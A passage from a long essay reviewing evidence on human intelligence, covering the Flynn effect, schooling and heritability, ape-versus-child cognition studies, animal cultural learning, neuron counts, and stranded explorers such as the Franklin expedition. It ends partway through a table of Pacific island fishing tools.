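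Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) conclude in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* that neither the rise nor the fall in scores reflects a change in general ability. Scores probably fell because some of the words in the test have gone out of use and Norwegian schools now spend less time on calculation by hand. A young Norwegian with a calculator can do far harder sums than his grandfather could, but the test measures arithmetic without a calculator, at which he is worse.

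The German results are harder to explain this way. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that secondary-school students' scores on figure puzzles fell by about 5 points in ten years. If particular items had become easier or harder relative to the rest, the test might no longer have measured the same thing, but the researchers found no such change. Scores had already dropped significantly by 2018, so pandemic school closures cannot be the whole explanation.

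In neighbouring Austria, by contrast, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 on all six parts of another test, including number series, word meanings and memory. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, report these gains from 1,392 people, though the earliest sample did not match the population in age and sex. They also describe an apparent decline in France that disappeared when other researchers allowed for changes in how hard the items were. Trends this uneven do not show that people in rich countries are becoming less intelligent.

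### Whether general ability rose

If the Flynn effect were a rise in *g*, the general factor, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely tied to it. For example, if *g* rose by 10 points, scores should rise by 8 points on a test with a *g* loading of 0.8 and by 5 points on one with a loading of 0.5. Pietschnig and Voracek found roughly the opposite pattern, with the smallest gains on crystallised tests, which they class as the most closely tied to *g*.

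Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, looked for the same pattern among 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, tested repeatedly between 1957 and 1999. Estimated general ability rose by 3.1 points a decade, but gains on eight of the eleven subtests differed from what their loadings predicted. The gain was 3.25 points a decade larger than predicted on coding, in which children match symbols to a key as fast as they can, and 3.25 points smaller on vocabulary. The model behind these estimates fitted the data poorly, perhaps because it allowed for only one general factor, so the exact figures are uncertain.

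Some researchers call such gains "hollow" because they do not follow *g*. Giangrande and colleagues reply that *g* is a statistical summary, not intelligence itself, and that nobody calls the damage from iodine deficiency or head injuries hollow, though these also lower some scores more than *g* would predict. They seem right to me about the value of the gains, but they concede that people improved more at particular kinds of thinking than at thinking in general, as Flynn believed.

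### What a year of school adds

People who spend longer in school score higher on intelligence tests, but this alone doesn't show that schooling raises scores, because children who score well also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies that each used one of three methods to address this problem, with a total of 615,812 participants.

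| Design | Participants | Gain per extra year of school (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores before their schooling diverged | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| Use a change in the law that kept some pupils in school longer | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

The first design is the weakest, because an early test measures ability imperfectly and some of the original difference between people remains. An example of the second comes from Norway, which added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, earlier in some municipalities than in others. The estimated gain was 3.7 points for each extra year, based on young men's later scores on the army's test. This design mainly measures the effect on pupils who would otherwise have left school, and the effect on others could differ.

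The third design uses the cutoff date for starting school. If the cutoff is 1 September, a child born on 31 August starts school a year before one born the next day. Researchers estimate how much scores rise with age among children in the same grade, and treat the extra jump at the cutoff as the effect of school. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

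The cutoff studies give the largest estimate but the least evidence that the benefit lasts. The children in them were about ten on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that retested them as adults. In the studies that controlled for earlier scores, the benefit of a year of school shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. In the studies of legal changes, it did not shrink significantly, even among people around 70. One possible reason it lasts is that more schooling leads to more demanding jobs, which keep the skills in use.

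Nobody has established whether yearly gains of 2 or 5 points keep adding up over twelve years of school. Later years may well add less than earlier ones, so multiplying the yearly gain by twelve could overstate the total.

School raised scores on tests of reasoning (fluid tests) as well as tests of knowledge (crystallised tests). In the cutoff studies, the gains were 5.1 and 5.4 points respectively. This weakens Pietschnig and Voracek's argument that schooling could not explain the large rise in fluid scores. It also means that fluid scores depend partly on teaching, even if the tests contain nothing that teachers taught directly. Most of the studies looked at separate tests, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether school had raised general ability or a collection of skills.

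### Why vocabulary can be more heritable than puzzles

Twin studies seem at first to suggest the opposite, because they often put the heritability of adult IQ as high as 80 per cent. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. If knowledge comes from culture and reasoning from the brain, scores on puzzles should be more heritable than scores on vocabulary tests.

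Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, tested this with 23 twin studies of 7,852 people in total. They measured each subtest's cultural load by the share of its items that publishers had to change when adapting the Wechsler adult test for 13 countries. Publishers changed 35 per cent of the vocabulary items, 8 per cent of the arithmetic items and 1 per cent of the items in Block Design, in which people copy a pattern with coloured blocks.

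Among adults, the subtests with a higher cultural load tended to be more heritable, with a correlation of 0.40. Among children the correlation was 0.30, which could have been chance. Cultural load correlated much more strongly with *g*, at more than 0.8 in both groups. These figures are rough because they come from only eleven subtests, but a separate study of 126 pairs of adult twins raised apart, using 42 tests, found a similar pattern.

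Cattell's investment theory has difficulty explaining why knowledge is more heritable than reasoning. If people build knowledge by applying fluid ability, genes should affect knowledge mainly through fluid ability. Differences in schools and homes add variation unrelated to genes, so knowledge should be at most as heritable as reasoning. Defenders can answer that everyone receives much the same education, but Kan and colleagues doubt this because schools differ so much. Defenders can also answer that learning words over many years demands more of *g* than any puzzle does, but Kan and colleagues object that this leaves unexplained why the heritability of IQ rises with age.

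They prefer an explanation that draws on a model the economist William Dickens and James Flynn published in 2001. Dickens and Flynn illustrated it with basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his friends enjoys the game more, so he plays more, gets into the school team and receives coaching. By eighteen he is far better than they are. Most of his advantage came from practice and coaching, but an identical twin raised elsewhere would probably have taken up basketball too. The whole advantage therefore appears genetic in a twin study.

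A made-up example shows how this could make vocabulary more heritable. Suppose genes and luck each produce differences with a standard deviation of 5 points on both a puzzle test and a vocabulary test. Each then contributes a variance of 25, so heritability is 50 per cent on both tests. Now suppose children with a genetic advantage seek out books and talkative friends, which doubles the effect of their genes on vocabulary but leaves their effect on puzzles unchanged. The genetic variance in vocabulary rises to 10², or 100, and heritability rises to 100/125, or 80 per cent. This process amplifies luck less because luck changes from year to year, while the effect of genes stays in the same direction.

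Dickens and Flynn designed the model for a different purpose, to explain how IQ could be highly heritable and still rise so fast. If environments account for a quarter of the variance in IQ, their effects have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. A 20-point rise would then require the average environment to improve by 2.7 standard deviations, making it better than 99.6 per cent of those a generation earlier, which is hard to believe.

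Their answer is that people also improve one another's surroundings. If half of any lasting gain comes back to a person as a further gain, because she seeks out harder books and better company, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or twice the original gain. If everyone around her improves as well, the share that comes back might be 0.8, and the total is then 1/(1 − 0.8), or five times the original. An outside improvement worth 4 points would raise one person's score by 8 points if she alone received it, but would raise the average by 20 if everybody did. The 7.5 points describe differences between individuals' scores, which already include the doubling, so they should be compared with the 8 points rather than the 20. To produce the 20-point rise, the average environment therefore has to improve by only 8/7.5, or about 1.1 standard deviations, instead of 2.7.

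The model shows that high heritability and a large cultural contribution are compatible. It is less certain whether the model describes what happened. Kan and colleagues could not test their explanation against the alternatives with the data they had, and in 2015 Pietschnig and Voracek knew of no direct evidence for the social part of the process.

Cultural load measures only how much a test has to change between countries that all have schools, so it misses any habit that schools everywhere teach. Publishers had to change none of the coding items and more than a third of the vocabulary items, yet in Louisville coding scores rose much faster than *g* predicted and vocabulary scores much more slowly. Scores on a test that needs little change between countries can therefore still depend heavily on the period in which people take it.

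### Whether reasoning leads knowledge

A more direct test of investment theory follows the same people over time. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe the usual method, the latent change score model. In its simplest form, the model for knowledge is

change in knowledge = *a* + *b* × (present knowledge) + *c* × (present fluid ability).

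Investment theory predicts that *c* is positive, meaning that if two children know the same amount today, the better reasoner will know more next year. A second equation, for changes in fluid ability, tests whether knowledge also improves reasoning. The estimates depend on the details of the model, which participants drop out, and how much people improve just from retaking the test.

The results do not settle whether investment theory is right. Fluid ability failed to predict later knowledge in the German pupils. The psychologists Emilio Ferrer and Jack McArdle followed Americans from childhood into early adulthood and reported in 2004 that fluid ability predicted later gains in mathematics and school achievement, but they found no such direct link with crystallised ability. In 2022, Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues found a closer connection in adults. People whose fluid ability declined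 fastest also tended to gain the least knowledge, or to lose the most. That fits investment theory, but it would also happen if ageing damaged both abilities at once.

### Knowledge of baseball against skill in reading

An experiment can separate knowledge from general skill more clearly by choosing people who have one without the other. In 1988 the education researchers Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie did this with 64 American pupils aged about 12 to 14. The pair sorted the pupils into four groups of 16, one for each combination of good or poor reading and high or low knowledge of baseball. Each pupil read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it with figures on a model field, retold it in words and picked out its most important sentences.

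Knowledge of baseball made a large difference and reading ability made little. The poor readers who knew the game did about as well as the good readers who knew it, and clearly better than the good readers who didn't. A fan who reads a sentence about a double play knows where the ball went and which runners are out. Someone who doesn't know the game has to work this out from the words, which may not contain enough information.

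The experiment shows how easily an observer could mistake knowledge for skill. A teacher who used only this passage would have concluded that the baseball fans were the better readers, but their advantage would have vanished if the passage had been about cricket. The experiment does not show that knowledge can replace reasoning in general, because reading skill is not the same as fluid intelligence. The poor readers who knew baseball had also learned the rules and tactics of a complicated game, which itself takes some ability.

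### The abilities that tests leave out

Test scores are much more useful for comparing generations, or people with different amounts of schooling, than for comparing humans with other animals. An IQ score shows how a person performed relative to other people and has no true zero, so the 36-point rise in fluid scores cannot be converted into a percentage of human intelligence.

Publishers add to the problem by discarding most questions that everyone gets right, because these do not help rank people. Almost any healthy adult can follow a story, explain a plan or learn a simple procedure by watching someone, so these abilities hardly affect an adult's score. Yet they set people apart from chimpanzees far more than the ability to solve a few extra matrix problems does.

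## Evidence from comparing humans with other apes

To study the abilities that nearly all people share, researchers need tests that apes can take too. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. A human experimenter tested each participant for three to five hours over several days.

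Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup and then switched the cups around. In another, she shook two cups, and the participant had to tell from the rattle which one held the reward. The other six tasks concerned what someone else was doing, seeing or trying to do. In one of these, the experimenter struggled to open a container, and the participant had to choose that container.

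| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding what others see and intend | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, which appear early in childhood and which children use to acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack. The researchers expect that a child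 who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

The equal physical scores depend partly on a task with a single trial. When a reward lay out of reach beside a stick, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees used the stick to get it, but only 23 per cent of the children did. The children were better at the other three tasks about causes, such as the rattling cup task. Without the stick task, the children would average 80 per cent on causes and the chimpanzees 63 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the special human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would be closer to the cognitive niche hypothesis.

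The social scores are uneven too. About two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees comes from the task of learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. The chimpanzees did as well as the children when participants had to point to the cup they wanted.

### Whether the comparison was fair

A human ran every test, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. The children were also shyer than the apes about new people and objects.

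Upbringing is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) note in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that the children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things, and most of the apes had not. In an earlier study by other researchers, 48 children were better than eight apes at finding a hidden object when someone pointed to it. But two of those apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, who had grown up in human surroundings, did about as well as the children.

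Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, tested the effect of upbringing by comparing apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory conditions with apes whose human carers had communicated with them constantly. The second group did better overall, especially at communication, and scored much like the children in the 2007 study. So a good part of the social gap between apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children may come from the children's experience rather than from skills that only humans have evolved.

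Leavens and colleagues also object that the apes were between 3 and 21 years old. Wobber and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, avoided this problem by giving 14 tasks to 48 children and 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged about two to four. On physical tasks, two-year-old children and apes did equally well. By three the children were ahead, and by four they were far ahead, while the apes had not significantly improved. On social tasks the children led from the start, and their lead grew. The researchers also followed a second group of apes for three years, and these apes improved at some tasks. Most could use the tool by about seven, but even at eight, most did not copy an action that someone had shown them.

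The equal physical scores therefore apply only to a short period in a child's life, and they can't show that adults reason about objects no better than chimpanzees do. The widening gap fits either explanation, because between the ages of two and four children learn thousands of words and start to count while their brains are still developing.

Results from monkeys are another reason for caution. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tasks to 13 macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys scored much like the apes. The chimpanzees did better than the macaques at spatial tasks and at using the stick, which no monkey managed. But the macaques did better at tasks meant to test understanding of others, perhaps because they follow a person's gaze by reflex. Tasks that barely separate macaques from chimpanzees could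 easily fail to detect a difference in reasoning between chimpanzees and children.

### Ayumu's memory for numbers

One well-known result seems to show chimpanzees outperforming humans on a memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then showed five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, for a fraction of a second before covering them with white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in numerical order from memory. Guessing the order would succeed on average once in 120 tries.

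The best performer, a young male called Ayumu, was right about 79 per cent of the time even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. All nine university students who tried the task were much less accurate, and their accuracy fell as the display time got shorter.

But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. He had ten sessions on this test, after long training on similar ones, and each student had a single session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people who were allowed to practise became as accurate as he was. Matsuzawa was scornful of research like this, saying "Really, I cannot believe this," according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). Still, a comparison between species is hard to interpret if only one has practised.

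The evidence does not support the claim that apes have better raw memory than humans. Ayumu's performance was remarkable, but practised humans can do the same. He was also an exceptional animal, and his mother Ai, the only other chimpanzee in the comparison, did worse than the average student.

Chimpanzees may also have less working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* reviews the evidence and estimates their limit at about two items, compared with about seven for humans. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, suggests a higher limit. It describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to avoid boxes they had already searched. The best ones remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven.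 But the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* adds that, unlike humans, they used no strategy to make the task easier. A person who searches a row from left to right only has to remember the last box. Part of humans' apparent advantage in memory may therefore come from using a better method, which they could have learned or thought of themselves.

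### Apes raised among humans

Raising an ape in a human household is the closest thing to giving it human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her for nine months with their baby son Donald, treating them as similarly as they could. Gua was quicker to respond to spoken requests at first, but Donald had overtaken her by the end, and she never spoke a word.

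Apes have too little control over their voices to speak, so later researchers gave them lexigrams, arbitrary symbols that stand for words. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* describes how a chimpanzee and a bonobo grew up with lexigrams at a research centre in Atlanta. Their carers spoke English to them all day, gestured, and pointed to lexigrams as they played indoors or looked for food in the woods. Indoors, pressing a symbol made an electronic voice say the word.

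The most famous ape from this research is Kanzi, a bonobo who learned his first lexigrams while researchers were trying, with little success, to teach his adoptive mother. In 1993 the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues reported a test that compared his understanding of spoken English at age eight with that of a two-year-old girl called Alia. Each heard about 660 requests, many of them too odd to have come up before. On most trials the speaker was out of sight, and the other people in the room wore headphones so they could not give the answer away.

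Kanzi carried out 72 per cent of the requests correctly and Alia 66 per cent. Kanzi did more than pick out familiar words. When told to make the toy dog bite the toy snake, he put the snake in the dog's mouth. But the linguist Robert Truswell re-examined the results in 2017 and found that Kanzi was right only about a fifth of the time when a request named two things joined by "and", such as the milk and the dog. When he failed, it was usually because he dealt with one and ignored the other. Alia was right on about two thirds of these requests. Truswell concluded that Kanzi could use the order of words but did not group them into phrases.

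Overall, Kanzi understood speech about as well as a two-year-old child, which no ape without such an upbringing is known to have done. But by age four, a typical child tells stories and asks why things happen. Kanzi lived to 44 and still used mostly one or two symbols at a time, usually to ask for something.

Human culture can therefore greatly improve an ape's abilities, but only up to a limit. The evidence comes from only a few animals, none of which had a fully human upbringing, and researchers disagree about how deeply it changed them. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation*, the boldest view is that a human home transforms an ape's mental development into something more like a child's. Kanzi's understanding of English is good evidence for some change of this kind, but a more complete human upbringing would have had to improve his abilities enormously to match those of even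 an ordinary six-year-old.

### What animals learn from one another

Apes learn from each other as well as from people. In 2011, Boyd and colleagues argued that animal traditions contain only behaviours that individuals can learn alone, or behaviours that combine a few things several individuals have learned. Two experiments published in 2024 make the first part of this claim hard to defend.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in total, a box that released peanuts at a Zambian sanctuary. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group. Over the next three months, 14 others learned to use the box.

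Alice Bridges and colleagues did something similar with bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach a drop of sugar water in a box. No bee solved this alone, even in colonies that had the box for up to 24 days. The first push gave no reward, so the researchers added one while training some bees as demonstrators, then removed it. Of 15 untrained bees paired with these demonstrators, 5 learned both steps, although they never received a reward for the first.

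Neither result proves that the animals could never have found the solution, since one animal in a larger group might have. But the chimpanzee result shows that the 10 per cent score on learning from a demonstration in the 2007 study understates how well chimpanzees learn from others. Chimpanzees did much better when they could watch another chimpanzee for months than when a human showed them something once.

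In both experiments, though, people invented the technique. The animals passed on a technique that was too hard for them to discover, but they did not improve it. Human cumulative culture requires people to pass on techniques and improve them, over and over.

Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, looked for improvement over generations in a transmission chain, in which each participant receives the previous one's results. Fifteen baboons learned to look at a grid of 16 squares, four of them red, for 400 milliseconds and then touch where the red ones had been. The researchers showed the first baboon in each chain 50 random patterns. The squares it touched, including its mistakes, became the patterns for the next baboon, and so on for twelve generations.

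The odds of success rose by about 16 per cent with each generation, so by the twelfth they were roughly five times as high. The patterns also became more regular. Four squares joined in a block, a line or a similar shape make up only 6 per cent of all possible patterns, but they became steadily more common, and the shapes that became common differed between chains. The same baboons did not improve when given new random patterns.

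Each baboon produced patterns slightly easier to remember than those it had received, though the baboons' memory did not improve. A computer passed the patterns from one baboon to the next, and the baboons never watched one another answer. This suggests that some of the order in human culture needs no special human ability and can come from repeated copying by animals that find some things easier to remember than others. Improving a harpoon is much more demanding than making a pattern easier to remember, however, because the harpoon also has to work for catching seals.

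Some researchers think the search for a uniquely human ability is unfair to apes. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that nobody demands proof of imitation or teaching before calling a human custom cultural. He had a point, since people also pick up many habits without either. But even by the same standard, nobody has seen another species build up a technique through dozens of improvements, as humans did with the kayak. The ingredients of human culture seem to be widespread among species, and humans seem to differ in how well they combine them and how long they keep building on the results.

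### Brain size and numbers of neurons

A rival explanation is that humans achieve more than other apes because they have larger brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even mixture and counting the cell nuclei in a small sample. The table shows approximate figures from this work, in billions. The great ape figures are partly estimates based on brain size.

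| Animal | Whole brain | Cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 6 to 7 |
| Baboon | 11 | 3 |
| Long-tailed macaque | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and about two and a half times as many in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of planning and reasoning. Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is built like any other primate's, only larger. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Humans have more neurons in the cortex than any other land animal.

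In 2024 the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi proposed that a general increase in the capacity to process information could explain most of what sets humans apart, without any special skill for culture. Kanzi's trouble with "and" would fit this proposal, since he might have lost track of the second object while he dealt with the first. It also fits that children pull ahead of other apes on physical as well as social tasks between the ages of two and four.

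Neuron counts, however, are a poor guide to scores on the tests. A long-tailed macaque has about an eighth of a chimpanzee's neurons and does almost as well. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds whose whole brain weighs about 15 grams, and the bumblebees that learned to open the box have only about a million neurons each. The tests may be too easy to show the benefits of a larger brain. Long-finned pilot whales are harder to explain, because a count published in 2014 gave them about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as humans. Whales have no hands and nowhere to keep a tool, so they may have little use for ideas about tools. If so, a large cortex is not enough by itself for human-like intelligence.

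## Evidence from explorers, isolated peoples and inventors

Humans and other apes differ in both brains and culture, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Comparing groups of humans avoids this problem. If one group thrives where another, equally intelligent, starves, the difference probably lies in what they know or own. Boyd and colleagues treat the many cases of European explorers stranded among people living comfortably as natural experiments, in which the two groups differed in knowledge but not in brains.

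### The Franklin expedition

In May 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two Royal Navy ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, to find a sea route around the north of Canada. He had a select crew, a large library and food for three years, and no earlier British polar expedition had been so well equipped. In September 1846 pack ice trapped both ships off King William Island. By April 1848, 24 of the 129 men had died, including Franklin. The other 105 set out on foot for a river more than 300 kilometres away, dragging boats on sledges. Some of them ate the dead, and all of them died, according to the University of Waterloo's *DNA matches identify four more sailors from Franklin expedition*.

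The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years. Their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, and the Netsilik taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sledges. He and his crew then completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. Boyd and colleagues conclude that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to use that intelligence, but lacked the Inuit's knowledge.

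This knowledge was detailed. The Netsilik and their neighbours made their best winter clothes from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They wore five layers on their feet. To keep water out, the women sewed with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They built snow houses over a pit, with a long entrance tunnel and a lining of skins, so that the room could reach 10 or even 20°C while the walls stayed frozen.

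They depended for food on seals, which keep holes open in the sea ice to breathe. A hunter looked for a hole under snow, because a seal can hear footsteps on bare ice. He opened the icy cover, smelled whether a seal still used the hole, and felt the shape of the cavity below with a curved piece of antler to learn where to aim. He then covered most of the hole again, hung a bit of down over the gap, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he struck with a harpoon whose head came off inside the seal but stayed attached to a line. An intelligent sailor could have thought of any one of these steps, but he would have needed nearly all of them to catch a seal.

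### Other reasons the men may have died

Most men on other British naval expeditions to the Arctic survived without knowing Inuit methods. Park and Stenton report in *Too far from shore* that six expeditions similar to Franklin's, between 1819 and 1855, lost an average of 1.67 per cent of their men a year, not much more than the 1.38 per cent in the navy as a whole. At those rates, Franklin would have lost five to seven men in three years. The other crews had inherited working methods of their own. They lived on stored food and lemon juice, wintered close to shore, and sent out parties to hunt and fish, some of which brought back thousands of pounds of fresh food.

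Franklin's ships froze in at least 20 kilometres from land, where this system failed. Archaeologists have found only one of the expedition's camps on the nearby coast, which suggests that the men rarely hunted there. Park and Stenton think that after 21 months on stored food the men were short of vitamin B1, which breaks down in storage. This deficiency causes beriberi, which begins with weakness and pain in the legs. People in Newfoundland fishing villages used to develop it after a few months on a similar winter diet. Beriberi would explain why the crew left a note reading "All well" in May 1847 but could not walk far a year later. At least 22 of the 105 men got less than 100 kilometres from the ships.

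For a long time, lead from the solder on the expedition's food tins was the most commonly suspected cause of the deaths. Swanston, Varney and colleagues (2018), in *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, used X-rays to map lead in the bones of men who died in the first winter and men who lived two years longer. If the lead had come from the voyage, the second group should have had more of it, but the bones of both groups looked similar to each other and to bones from a naval cemetery in Antigua. The samples came from only 13 people and the method shows only relative amounts, but nothing in the results suggests that lead was decisive.

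In *Victorian prescience*, Millar (2023) finds little support for the other illnesses either. The skeletons show few signs of scurvy, although fatal scurvy may leave none, and researchers who tested two of the men for tuberculosis DNA found none. Botulism from badly made tins should have killed people well before the end of the second year.

Vitamin deficiency is compatible with the cultural explanation, though. Ringed seals probably lived under the ice around the ships, and their fresh meat would have supplied the missing vitamin. Park and Stenton consider the Inuit way of catching them "quite beyond the capabilities of the British sailors". If Park and Stenton are right, the men died of an illness they could have prevented had they known how to catch the seals.

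The size of the party is a stronger objection. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne 2020) describes a 23-man expedition under John Ross and his nephew James that got stuck on a nearby peninsula in 1829. About a hundred Inuit settled close by. The Rosses bought fur clothes from them, learned to trap animals, and obtained 2,800 salmon in the summer of 1831. The party survived four Arctic winters and lost three men, only one of them to scurvy. James Ross spoke the local language fluently, which must have helped. But even this party never became self-sufficient, and it lived partly on food left by a wrecked British ship during the last winter.

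Franklin's 105 survivors outnumbered that whole Inuit community, and they had no interpreter. They chose a route along a coast with so little game that the Inuit seldom went there. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition* (2025) quotes Connie Wren-Gunn, who wrote an Inuit oral history of the expedition, as saying that the area could never have fed so many men. A group of 105 Netsilik might also have starved there, but they would probably have known not to go there in such numbers.

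It is unclear whether British explorers refused to learn from the Inuit. In *Going native in the north*, Cavell (2009) read the press coverage of the search for Franklin and found that in the early 1850s most writers assumed his men had adopted the Inuit way of life to survive, and evidently saw no shame in it. Almost none of the men's own papers survive, so their views are unknown. Ross's crew, however, would not eat seal until they were close to starving.

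Boyd and colleagues' argument is weakest in its reliance on the two years Franklin's men were in the ice. The men spent nearly all that time on board, eating stored food and expecting the ice to release them. They had at most a few months to live off the land, and by then many were ill. Their fate is good evidence that intelligent adults can't replace missing knowledge quickly in an emergency, but much weaker evidence about what a small, healthy group could work out in ten years.

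### Burke, Wills and the nardoo plant

In April 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King returned to Cooper Creek, in Australia's dry interior, after crossing the continent, and found that their support party had left that same day. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern with hard spore cases that people grind into flour. The explorers learned to gather and grind it themselves, but they grew steadily weaker even though they ate plenty. Wills wrote in his journal that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", apart from the weakness. He and Burke were dead by early July, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha, and a rescue party found him alive in September.

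In 1994 the chemists John Earl and Barry McCleary proposed in *Nature* that the explorers had been harmed by an enzyme in nardoo that destroys vitamin B1. The traditional preparation, which included roasting the spore cases and mixing the flour with plenty of water, would have made nardoo much safer, but the explorers had apparently copied only part of the method. However, no doctor examined Burke or Wills, and they may have died of scurvy or hunger instead. Burke had also fired a gun to scare off Yandruwandha visitors, which probably made them less willing to help. King survived mainly because the Yandruwandha fed him, rather than because he had mastered their methods.

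### What the Polar Inuit lost

A people can lose knowledge that its ancestors had. Two explorers who wintered with the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland in 1853 and 1861 found that they had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fish spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. According to Boyd and colleagues, an epidemic in the 1820s had killed the older, knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings.

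In about 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their declining population began to grow. Around 1900 their kayaks still resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island more than the slim ones of West Greenland, as we would expect if they had learned kayak-building from the visitors.

The kayak may have disappeared before the epidemic, since John Ross reported that the Polar Inuit had no boats when he met them in 1818. More sea ice in those years could also have made kayaks less useful. But a shortage of wood can't fully explain the loss, because the visitors had to work with the same materials.

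In one respect, the Polar Inuit are better evidence than the Franklin expedition. They were at home in the Arctic, had decades to think, and remembered that kayaks, bows and leisters had existed, but they still could not recreate them. Someone who knows what a bow is for evidently still has a lot to work out, such as how to keep a short bow made of driftwood or antler from snapping. Inuit bow makers solved that problem by lashing a web of sinew to the bow's back.

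### Tasmania and the size of populations

Tasmanians may have suffered a similar but much larger loss. To explain this, Henrich devised his equation linking skill to the number of learners. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants made about two dozen kinds of tools. People on the mainland also had boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and axes with handles. The archaeologist Rhys Jones, who dug in Tasmania in the 1960s, found that bone tools became rarer over several thousand years and vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time.

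Critics doubt how much of this was loss. Some of the mainland tools may date from after the separation, in which case the Tasmanians never had them. Giving up fish may have been sensible for people with plenty of seals and shellfish. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian tools were adequate for the food people there hunted and gathered. Tasmania is also a single case, so nobody can tell from it whether the small population was the cause.

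The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd therefore compared ten island societies in the Pacific, using early records of their fishing tools.

| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of fishing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 |
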